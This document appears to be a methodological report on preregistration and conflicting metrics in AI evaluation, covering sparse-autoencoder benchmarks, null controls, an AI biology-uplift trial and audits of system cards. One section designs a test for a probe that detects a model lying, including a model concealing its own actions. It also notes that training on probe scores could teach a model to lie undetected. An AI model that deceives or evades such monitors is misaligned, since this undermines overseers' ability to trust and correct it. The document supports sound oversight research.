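| ReLU and the other six | The other six | ReLU, on probing with one latent (with more than 200 latents active) |

Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a broad concept, such as words starting with S, fails to activate on some of those words because narrower latents activate instead. Karvonen and colleagues argue that nobody can meaningfully combine the eight metrics into one score, because users have different priorities and any weighting would be arbitrary. A team can still choose one metric as its primary endpoint, but it has to say what it wants the SAE for.

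Some of the metrics are also poor guides to quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several of them on artificial data for which the true features are known. One was spurious correlation removal (SCR), in which researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data where all the doctors are men. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. The correlation between SCR and how well the SAEs matched the true features was +0.65 when Chanin switched off 10 latents, −0.15 with 100, and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents switched off, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

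The number of latents can determine whether a better SAE scores higher or lower, so naming "SCR" as the primary endpoint would be as vague as naming "mortality". Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and a related test, targeted probe perturbation. Both were among the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best, so its lead is less secure than it looked in 2025. However, Matryoshka also did best on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. RAVEL's overall score barely varied between runs in Chanin's tests.

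The metrics agreed least when comparing similar SAEs, which is where researchers most need them. The average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four versions of the Matryoshka design. Among the similar ones, the rankings from probing with one latent and probing with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Four SAEs give only a rough estimate of a correlation, but Chanin also trained each Matryoshka version from three random starting points. On several metrics, including probing with one latent, a different version scored best for each starting point, so a team that trained each version once could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

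Scoring the same SAE twice gives different results. Chanin calculates how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. The gap is 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, where the average score was only 0.094. These figures are a sensible starting point for a registered margin, although they come from one SAE and the noise may differ on others.

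Steering results can depend just as much on the summary measure. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether steering works as strongly in an agent that uses tools as in a chat. The usual measure is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, so a ratio above 1 means that steering has a stronger effect in the agent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.966 (95% interval 0.941 to 0.992) when calculated across all the steering strengths tested, but 1.108 (1.060 to 1.166) at the greatest strength alone. Both ratios came from the same responses and differed significantly from 1, in opposite directions.

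Pinto argues for comparing the strength at which steering reaches half its full effect. Llama needed stronger steering to reach that point in the agent (5.9) than in chat (4.8). The half-effect strength is a better primary endpoint than a ratio at one strength because it uses the whole curve. But it still leaves choices that can affect the result, since the interval for Llama's difference includes zero under a registered rule for dropping the highest strengths.

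### Random networks and other null controls

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, so standard analyses produced apparent brain activity that tracked the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain none. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods have all found such explanations in networks with random weights.

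The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on many randomized networks and compare the results. If T is the metric and B is the number of randomized networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. With 20, it is about 0.048, which is enough for a single test at the 5% level. But a researcher who probes 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 randomized networks.

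The paper applies this test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes read activations from BERT, a 2018 language model, and from 100 randomized copies of it. The probes on the real BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the probes on the randomized copies. In a second experiment, probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better on BERT than on the randomized copies only at the middle layers.

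These results show only that accuracy above chance is not enough to establish that a model has learned to compute sentiment. A review's words reveal a lot about whether it is positive, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers. The randomized copies therefore measure how much of the probe's accuracy does not depend on training BERT. Training may still have added something, since the gap between BERT and its copies grew in the later layers.

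Researchers can also randomize only some layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained model. Each control rules out a different explanation for a result. For example, keeping the trained word embeddings (the numbers that first represent each word) and randomizing everything after them tests whether the later layers add anything. The registered plan should name the control, and someone has to check that it runs. Pinto registered a rule that each steering direction had to beat random ones before its results could enter the analysis, but the check never ran. Applying it later removed one set of results, but none that the main finding relied on.

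#### Scoring an explanation without reading it

Explanation scores need a different control. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied a common test in which a language model judges whether the marked words in each passage fit the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE results, the software that prepared the passages put an average of 3.6 marks on inactive passages and 1.9 on active ones. A simple rule could therefore classify most passages by counting the marks.

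| Question | Registered? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How well does counting work if the rule is told how many marks inactive passages carry? | Yes | Balanced accuracy 0.969, against 0.838 for language models |
| How well does it work if the rule has to infer that number? | No | 0.905, against 0.838 |
| Does the second rule work on 500 new features? | Yes | 0.902, against 0.844 |
| Does it work on another model, Gemma? | No | 0.837, against 0.794, too few runs to tell |
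| Do language models score lower once the clue is gone? | Yes | One did not (a change of −0.001), and another scored 0.028 higher |
| Does a similar clue, the position of the strongest activation, change how features rank? | Yes | Harm not shown |

Chen found the second rule after looking at the data, then froze it and tested it on features not used to find it. Its accuracy hardly changed, which is much stronger evidence than the first result alone. Chen also marks unregistered analyses with a dagger throughout the paper and lists the deviations from the plan. However, the registrations are in a file that Chen says will be released with the code, and readers have to trust the dates until there is an independent timestamp.

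Counting marks would have scored higher than the language models did, and removing that shortcut did not lower the scores of the two models Chen retested, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models earned their scores that way. The results also don't show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong, but the test for damage to the rankings was weak evidence either way. When Chen deliberately added a clue to half the features, the test detected harm in none of 200 trials, apparently because the clue raised the scores without reordering the features much.

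Interpretability studies should report the best score achievable without the explanation, and repeat the test with explanations shuffled between features. On passages without a position clue, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanation and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. An explanation score can therefore measure explanations, but a high score alone does not prove that it does.

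### Exploration and claims about safety

Much interpretability research has no obvious endpoint to register. Someone browsing an SAE for unexpected concepts, for example, does not yet have a hypothesis. Lan and colleagues think it is healthy for a new field to start free-form, since nobody is sure yet what good experimental practice looks like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its framework. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving and identifies six research orientations with different goals.

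Registering too early could also commit a team to a bad metric. A team that registered SCR with 500 latents as its metric in 2025 would have had to judge its SAEs by a score that tends to fall as they improve. It could have amended the plan after Chanin's audit, but exploring the metrics before registering would have been better.

A developer should still register a test on new data before announcing that its tool detects deception or citing the tool in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). Both imply that the tool will work on cases nobody has tried, and people may rely on that claim when deciding whether to release a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A registered test on new data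 makes the developer's claim falsifiable and checks whether it is predictive.

Papers often use causal language for results that establish something weaker. Lin and Liu checked ten papers for a section listing the assumptions behind their causal claims and found none. They judged that the researchers in five of the papers had treated a metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed, and that those in three more had partly done so.

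The sample has only ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately, and they used one coder. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no such section would be compatible with as many as 26% of all papers having one. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but that result means little because the two coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, where such a section would not appear. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a metric for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, and their agreement on this question was only moderate (kappa 0.43). The audit supports asking authors to state their assumptions, but it cannot show how common the problem is.

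Exploration can still lead to a confirmatory claim, as it did with Chen's counting rule. Pinto registered a method for predicting how the effective steering strength would shift in new models. The method failed, and Pinto reported it as refuted. Both results are more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a tool than another successful demonstration on the data that inspired the tool.

### Registering a test of a deception probe

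Suppose the invented laboratory has built a probe that seems to detect when its new model is lying. The team has tried many layers, training sets and types of classifier, and now wants to use the probe in a safety case. Besides the entries that any evaluation needs, the team might register the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe flags most deceptive responses in new scenarios and about 1% of honest ones |
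| Deceptive response | The model says something false that it answered correctly when asked neutrally. Two reviewers label each response without seeing the probe's score, and a third settles disagreements |
| Probe | The classifier in file 1, frozen before an outside group writes the test scenarios |
| Test data | 400 deceptive responses, 100 of each of four kinds, and 4,000 honest ones, no two from the same scenario. The honest responses come from scenarios that also give the model a reason to lie |
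| Threshold | The score that 1% of 10,000 other honest responses exceed |
| Primary endpoint | Recall, the share of the 400 deceptive responses that the probe flags at this threshold |
| Decision rule | The probe passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for recall is above 50% and it flags no more than 60 of the 4,000 honest responses |
| Text-only baseline | A language model that reads the same transcripts but not the activations, with the same training data and its threshold set in the same way |
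| Random-network control | 99 copies of the model that keep its word embeddings but have random weights elsewhere. Each processes the same transcripts, and the team trains a new probe on its activations |
| Secondary endpoints | AUROC, recall for each kind of deception, and the share of the baseline's misses that the probe catches |

AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. It is a common summary of how well a probe separates the two groups, but it can make a probe sound more useful than it is. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to 30%.

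The false-alarm rate has to be low because lies may be rare. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive, and the probe catches 62% of the lies but also flags 1% of honest answers. Among a million responses, it will flag 620 lies and about 10,000 honest answers, so only about 6% of its alarms will be right. Such a probe could select responses for people to review, but it should not block them automatically.

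Testing on new scenarios matters because a probe can learn the topics of its training examples instead of deception. Lee and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which an SAE feature linked to refusals in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. The honest responses, like the deceptive ones, must come from scenarios that tempt the model to lie, or the probe could succeed by detecting the temptation instead of the lie.

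Suppose the probe flags 248 of the 400 deceptive responses, a recall of 62% (90% interval 58% to 66%), and 44 of the 4,000 honest ones. The probe passes. The text-only baseline flags 220 deceptive responses, or 55%. The probe catches 78 that the baseline misses and misses 50 that the baseline catches, so its advantage is 7 points (90% interval 2.4 to 11.6). The best of the 99 random-network probes has a recall of 31%, which gives p = 1/100.

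The laboratory tests these three results in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It registers the claim that each outcome would allow.

| Recall test | Better than text alone | Better than random networks | What the laboratory may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not tested | Not tested | No claim that the probe detects deception |
| Passes | Fails | Not tested | The probe detects deception in scenarios like these, but the activations have not been shown to help |
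| Passes | Passes | Fails | The probe catches more than the baseline, but its signal may not depend on what the later layers learned |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The probe catches more than the baseline, using something the later layers learned |

The secondary endpoints can narrow the laboratory's claim, but a good secondary result, such as an AUROC of 0.97, cannot make up for a failure on recall, the primary endpoint. The plan requires the laboratory to exclude from its claim any kind of deception for which recall is below 30%. Suppose recall is 80% for false statements about the outside world, 76% for invented sources, 70% for false claims about the model's abilities, and 22% for concealing its own actions. The average is 62%, so the primary endpoint still passes, but the laboratory can claim detection only for the first three. The probe therefore does not support a safety case that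 depends on catching a model that conceals its actions.

Even the strongest claim in the table does not establish that the model uses the signal when it decides to lie. The probe might pick up something that only accompanies lying. To test that, the laboratory could remove the signal and see whether the model lies less, but Lin and Liu caution that a null result might mean only that the model stores the information in several places. The monitoring claim does not need this causal evidence, but it does need a new test whenever the laboratory retrains the model, especially if the laboratory has used the probe's scores in training, because the model could then learn to lie without triggering the probe.

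## Reporting metrics that disagree

The plan for the deception probe specified in advance what the laboratory could claim if its results conflicted. Few real studies have such a plan. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, for example, the same scaffold made models safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. The research nonprofit Active Site had a harder case in 2025, because most of its other results pointed the opposite way from the primary endpoint it had registered.

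*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on a warm-up task and four harder ones, using low-risk materials. The staff who scored their samples did not know who had used AI.

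The primary endpoint was success at all three "core" tasks, since someone who fails at any one of them cannot make a virus. The table gives the main results.

| Result | Status | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Primary | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | Secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
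| Molecular cloning (core) | Secondary | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | Secondary | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | Secondary | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Cell culture, full attenders only | Supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |
| Success at a typical task, all tasks pooled | Post hoc | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | |
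| Steps on which each group was ahead | Post hoc | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | | |

The p-values are one-sided. Each is the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. The primary endpoint's p-value is high because the AI group did slightly worse. Two-sided tests would roughly double the small p-values.

### Why the results conflict

The main reason is that hardly anyone completed all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. The planning assumption for the internet group was about right for cell culture, at 53%, but too high for molecular cloning (58.5% assumed, 18.4% actual) and virus production (42% assumed, 11.8% actual).

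This is the floor effect described earlier, and the composite endpoint made it worse by requiring success at every core task. Only nine people completed all three. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at virus production and 4 of them completed all three tasks. In the internet group, 9 succeeded at virus production and 5 completed all three. The AI group did better at two of the three core tasks but had one fewer finisher, and two more would have put it ahead.

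Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual sample-size formula, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

What the trial ruled out depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The plan assumed a gain of 21.6 percentage points, which is very unlikely given that the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 better. But the plan also assumed that AI would multiply the completion rate by about 2.15, and the trial doesn't rule that out, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The registered measure was the difference, so Hong and colleagues can fairly claim to have excluded the gain they assumed. But this is weak reassurance about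 people with more than eight weeks, because when only 6.6% finish without help, even doubling that rate adds only 6.6 points.

The metrics also measure different things. The primary endpoint counts people who finished, while the 22 steps mostly track how far people got. Four of the steps record only participants' own reports that they had started a task. AI might help people start and make progress without helping them finish. In a registered exploratory analysis, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02).

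The count of 21 steps out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are far from independent. Nobody reaches a later step without passing the earlier ones, and the same people attempted all the tasks. Hong and colleagues had also registered a simpler measure of partial progress, with one milestone for each task. The AI group was ahead on three of the four milestones, but not significantly on any of them. On the fourth, for virus production, each group had ten successes, so the AI group, which was slightly larger, had a slightly lower success rate. The post hoc list of steps replaced that milestone with an easier one, on which the AI group was ahead.

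The original scoring also missed many failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They focused on one step in molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right materials. In the original scoring, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials passed, but many had requested both correct and incorrect items and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues scored what people actually used, failures rose from 4 to 27. Four more people chose the right materials but the wrong method.

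That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on work, and 12 of them did, or 41%. Under the original scoring, it was 12 of 56, or 21%. The AI group's trouble with this task therefore came at least partly from bad choices, which the models had often recommended, and less from poor technique than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. Their recount does not change the primary endpoint, which depended on the finished product. It also can't show whether the AI group's lead on this step was real, because it covered only that group, and the internet group may have benefited just as much from the lenient scoring.

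### The changes to the plan

Hong and colleagues disclose several changes. Most importantly, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the study ended but before unblinding. They explain that participants had received only small amounts of one material, and that they based the new mark on what their own staff could achieve.

The change was reasonable, because the team did not know which results belonged to which group, and a task that trained staff would struggle to pass is a poor test of novices. However, the team may well have known that few people were passing, and it reports success only under the new mark. It should also have reported the results under the original mark.

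Readers can work out that the change did not matter for the primary endpoint. Anyone who met the original mark also met the lower one, so the original mark could only have reduced the number of finishers. In the case most favorable to AI, all four finishers in the AI group would have met the original mark and none of the five in the internet group would have. Even then, the registered analysis would have given P = 0.06. The same reasoning does not apply to the secondary result for virus production, which could have changed considerably.

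The second change was to the statistical test. The original registration specified a z-test, and the later analysis plan, also registered before unblinding, specified Fisher's exact test. Hong and colleagues made the change because there were so few successes. The z-test relies on an approximation that works badly when successes are rare, and Fisher's exact test does not need it.

That reason is sound for the primary endpoint, which had nine successes, but not for cell culture, which had 95. A standard z-test on the published cell culture counts gives P = 0.04, or 0.06 with the usual correction for small samples. The team may therefore have given up a significant result by changing the test, so it is hard to suspect them of choosing the test to get one. The 5% threshold also means little here, since the two P values fall on either side of it but come from the same data and differ only in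 the approximation used.

The team had made two smaller changes earlier. On the second day, it added an easier pass mark that let people move on from the warm-up task. It also lowered the quantity required for cloning samples before anyone had submitted one. Neither change raises much concern, because there were few or no results to see at the time.

### The unadjusted secondary endpoints

Hong and colleagues did not adjust the four secondary endpoints for multiplicity. They argue that an adjustment would be too conservative because each task reflects a distinct skill. This is close to Rubin's argument that separate claims need no joint correction, and it is stronger here because the team published all four results. Leaving the endpoints unadjusted also suits a study meant to detect danger. However, four independent tests of useless models would produce at least one false alarm about 19%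 of the time.

The decision about adjustment made no difference for the full set of participants, because none of the four results was significant even without one. It matters for the result among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The p-value for that result was 0.025, and a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would require it to be below 0.0125.

Someone determined to make a weapon would presumably not skip sessions, so the participants who attended every session may be the more relevant group. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in, so comparing only those who stayed loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The comparison excluded similar numbers, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, so serious bias is unlikely. Hong and colleagues had registered this comparison as a supporting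 analysis, and readers should treat it as one.

The paper's discussion section, however, states that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance". "May have improved" would have been accurate, because the registered secondary test was not statistically significant and the evidence for an improvement comes from participants with full attendance and the exploratory analysis of time.

### How people summarized the trial

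The abstract rightly starts with the primary endpoint and labels the pooled estimate as post hoc. It concludes that the models did not "substantially increase" how often novices completed complex procedures, but that people who had them did modestly better. Both claims are slightly too strong. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, so it cannot rule out a substantial relative increase, and the modest benefit comes mainly from post hoc estimates whose intervals are consistent with no benefit. The body of the paper is more careful and acknowledges that low completion rates limit what the primary result can show.

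Active Site also published a summary for general readers. It reports the null result first and then describes a "positive trend", with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 steps. The paper's count is 21 of 22, and the summary does not explain the difference. More seriously, the summary follows the primary result immediately with an estimate that AI multiplied success by between 0.69 and 2.4, which matches the post hoc model's interval for the core tasks. It omits the much wider interval from the registered analysis, 0.24 to 2.62.

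Secondary accounts can introduce further labelling errors. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the estimate is of success at a whole task. The commentary also compares this result with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with AI scored far higher than those without. It treats the two studies as complementary because Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning, while the other study measured physical work. This explains the contrast better than assuming that one of the studies is wrong.

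According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice, while others concluded that 2025 models were too weak. Both explanations, like the title of the reanalysis, rest on the premise that AI did not help, which the trial did not establish. The reanalysis does give a good reason not to apply the result to current systems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and performed better on poorly written questions.

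Another objection is that novice uplift was the wrong thing to measure. People with some training know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a better model before novices do. Past attackers have also included trained scientists, such as members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may learn of the danger too late. The usual reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts, so even a small improvement in their chances could matter. Novices are also easier to study, because experts differ so much in experience that a trial needs more of them or has to compare each person's work with and without AI.

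The objection is good, but it limits how the trial can be used without making the result less accurate. Completion by novices is a reasonable primary endpoint for a claim about novices. A developer that wants to claim its model is safe in the hands of a biology graduate needs a different trial, with that claim registered from the start.

### What CONSORT 2025 requires

Medical journals have rules for reporting trials like this one. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the latest version of the guidelines that COMPare used to judge the five journals. It is a 30-item checklist of the minimum that a report of any randomized trial should contain, and Hong and colleagues write that their study satisfies it. These items matter most when metrics disagree:

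| Item | What the report must give |
|---|---|
| 3 | Where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan |
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reasons |
| 14 | The exact definition of every prespecified primary and secondary outcome |
| 26 | For each of those outcomes, the numbers analyzed, each group's result, and the size and precision of the effect |
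| 28 | Any other analyses, with the prespecified ones distinguished from the post hoc ones |
| 30 | Limitations, including imprecision and, where relevant, multiplicity |

The 2025 version added the analysis plan to item 3, and unplanned outcomes and analyses to item 10. For yes-or-no outcomes, item 26 asks for both absolute and relative effects, which would have let readers see the contrast between an absolute effect of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15.

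The longer companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), adds that researchers should say when they made each change, describe every component of a composite outcome as a secondary outcome, and avoid reporting only the statistically significant secondary results in the abstract.

Hong and colleagues did most of this well. They reported each core task separately, gave absolute and relative effects, and dated and explained their changes. Under the guide, an abstract should give the size and precision of the effect on the primary outcome, but theirs gives only the two percentages and a p-value. The only ratio it gives with an interval is the post hoc estimate of about 1.4.

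The checklist does not specify what researchers should conclude when outcomes conflict. It calls only for an interpretation consistent with the results, so a team can report all 30 items and still write a misleading first sentence. Its developers stress that it is not a tool for judging a trial's quality.

### From conflicting results to one claim

A laboratory with conflicting results should begin with a single table of every metric it registered, in the order the plan lists them, with both groups' results and an interval for each difference. Unregistered results go at the bottom, marked as post hoc. The laboratory should fill in the whole table before anyone drafts the abstract, because an awkward result is much harder to leave out of the table than out of the text.

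The laboratory then bases its main claim on the primary endpoint alone. It reports secondary results next, labeled as secondary, and can use them to qualify the main claim but not to replace it. These limits apply to the laboratory's claims and need not restrict its actions. If a secondary result suggests that a model helps people make weapons, the developer can strengthen its safeguards immediately and confirm the result later.

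The next job is to find out why the metrics disagree, since the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | See whether the primary endpoint's interval includes effects large enough to matter | Call the result inconclusive and run a larger or easier test |
| Different constructs | Ask whether the metrics would still disagree with unlimited data | Report them separately and explain which decision each one informs |
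| Scoring | Re-mark a sample of the raw records from both groups, without knowing which is which | Correct the scores in both groups and publish the old and new results |

More than one cause can apply, as all three did at Active Site. A team that finds only low statistical power should not invent a deeper explanation for a disagreement that may be due to chance.

Averaging metrics that disagree hides the disagreement. The trial's post hoc model did something similar, though more carefully, by pooling results from all five tasks. It estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the AI group had fewer finishers, because the estimate also drew on tasks where that group did better. This is a legitimate way to estimate the effect on a typical task. But the pooled figure cannot replace the primary endpoint, because a person who fails one core task does not make a virus, however well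 the other tasks go. If a team thinks progress through the steps is the better measure, it should define the steps and register them as an endpoint for the next trial.

Finally, the laboratory should not present a null result as evidence of safety unless the result also passes a non-inferiority test. Hong and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin because they designed their trial to detect a benefit. Their interval is consistent with AI adding 6.9 percentage points to a completion rate of 6.6%. A developer that cited the trial as evidence that its model was safe would be misinterpreting the small number of finishers.

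Quantum Zeitgeist, a technology news site, ran the story under the headline *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The figure is accurate, but it is a secondary result, and the headline omits the 55% who succeeded without AI. "AI gives novices no help in making viruses, trial shows" would be just as bad in the other direction, because it presents an inconclusive result as reassuring. A good headline would be "Few novices finished lab tasks with or without AI, leaving its effect unclear".

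## Checking a finished report against its plan

Readers can judge the changes in Active Site's trial because the team registered a plan and disclosed most of the departures from it. When researchers disclose less, someone has to compare the plan with the finished report line by line. COMPare did this for medical trials, and its method needs only small changes to work on an AI safety paper or a system card.

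The auditor first finds the earliest plan whose date an outsider can confirm, for example through a registry entry or a posted hash. Registries usually keep old versions, so the auditor should use the last one from before testing began. The auditor then lists every metric in the plan, with its rank, its scoring rule, the number of attempts and the result that would count as safe. The auditor should finish this list before opening the report, because someone who already knows the results can easily read a vague plan as matching them.

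The auditor then searches the whole report, including footnotes and appendices, for each metric and gives it a code. A metric is "reported" if it has the same definition and rank as in the plan, "missing" if the report gives no result for it, "re-ranked" if it has moved between primary and secondary, and "redefined" if the team measured or scored it differently. A metric that appears only in the report is "added". If a system card names no primary endpoint, the auditor can treat its first safety result as one, since that is the result most readers will remember.

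For each departure, the auditor also records whether the report discloses it. A sentence such as "we have improved our evaluations" should not count as disclosure, because readers cannot tell from it what changed. A second person should code the report independently, and the developer should have a chance to correct mistakes before the audit is published.

### An invented system card

Suppose the invented laboratory registers a plan to compare its next model, Model D, with Model B. The primary endpoint is the share of 500 jailbreak prompts that work at least once in ten attempts. The four secondary endpoints are refusals of harmful requests, biased answers, agreement with users' mistakes (tested with multiple-choice questions) and false claims of tool use. The laboratory then publishes this:

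> Model D refuses 97.2% of harmful requests, up from 96.8% for Model B, and it refuses only 4.0% of harmless ones, down from 6.5%. It resists 98.6% of jailbreak attempts (Model B: 99.0%) and gives biased answers to 3.1% of questions (Model B: 3.0%). It agrees with users' mistakes in 12% of conversations (Model B: 13%). We had planned to test this with multiple-choice questions but used open-ended conversations, which are closer to real use.

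Nothing in the paragraph looks wrong until the auditor sets it beside the plan.

| Metric | In the plan | In the system card | Code | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts that work at least once in ten attempts | Primary | Third result, given as a share of attempts | Re-ranked and redefined | No |
| Harmful requests refused | Secondary | First result | Re-ranked | No |
| Biased answers | Secondary | Same definition | Reported | |
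| Agreement with users' mistakes | Secondary, multiple choice | Open-ended conversations | Redefined | Yes |
| False claims of tool use | Secondary | No result | Missing | No |
| Harmless requests refused | Not mentioned | Second result | Added | No |

COMPare counted declared changes as correct reporting, so by its rule the laboratory correctly reported two of its five planned metrics. The loss of the primary endpoint matters most. Of the 5,000 attempts on each model (ten for each of 500 prompts), 70 succeeded against Model D and 50 against Model B. The 70 successes could have come from as few as 7 prompts or as many as 70, or 1.4% to 14% of the prompts. For Model B the range is 1% to 10%. Model D could therefore be anywhere from 8.6 percentage points better to 13 points worse on the registered endpoint, so the auditor should ask the laboratory for the number of prompts that had at least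 one success against each model.

Even when a laboratory discloses that it switched from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, the auditor should ask when it made the switch and what the results on the original questions were. In Gringras's comparison, that switch moved the sycophancy score by about 20 points.

### When there is no plan

Most system cards have no registered plan. The auditor can instead compare the card with the developer's previous one, with the developer's safety framework, or with the default scoring of any public benchmark the developer used.

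A test that has disappeared since the previous card is worth asking about, although it may have been dropped because it became too easy. A framework can show whether a threshold has moved, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this easier to check with a section on changes to the company's thresholds since the previous report. But frameworks seldom fix the metric that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show this. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had the same difficulty. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described defining in advance which results would exceed a threshold as still a long-term goal.

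A benchmark's default scoring is a better standard in one respect, because the developer under audit usually did not write it and could not have fitted it to the result. An unexplained departure from it is good evidence that the developer made a choice. However, this comparison cannot be used to detect other benchmarks that the developer ran but did not report.

A rough calculation shows that a missing test is much weaker evidence of concealment when there is no registered plan. Suppose honest developers retire 30% of their tests between one card and the next, while developers that hide bad results drop 40%. If the two kinds are equally common, one missing test raises the probability that a developer is hiding something from 50% to only 57%. Now suppose the tests were in a registered plan, and honest developers leave out 3% without explanation while the others leave out 13%. One missing test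 then raises the probability to 81%. These rates are invented, and the medical audits suggest that honest but disorganized teams lose far more than 3% of what they register. Still, without a plan, an auditor should ask the developer about a missing test, not call it outcome switching.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to auditing a developer's deciding metric. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

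According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR judged that the accurate summary was 15 answers of "unlikely" after follow-up and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

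The follow-up is a bigger problem than the miscount, although METR classed it as minor because the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure on staff. If some people misread the question, some of the eleven reassuring answers were probably mistakes too, and nobody checked those. Checking only the unwelcome answers can only make the total more reassuring. The scale was also too coarse, because "unlikely" covered any probability below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. A one-page plan with a finer scale and a rule to follow up with everyone or no one would have prevented both problems.

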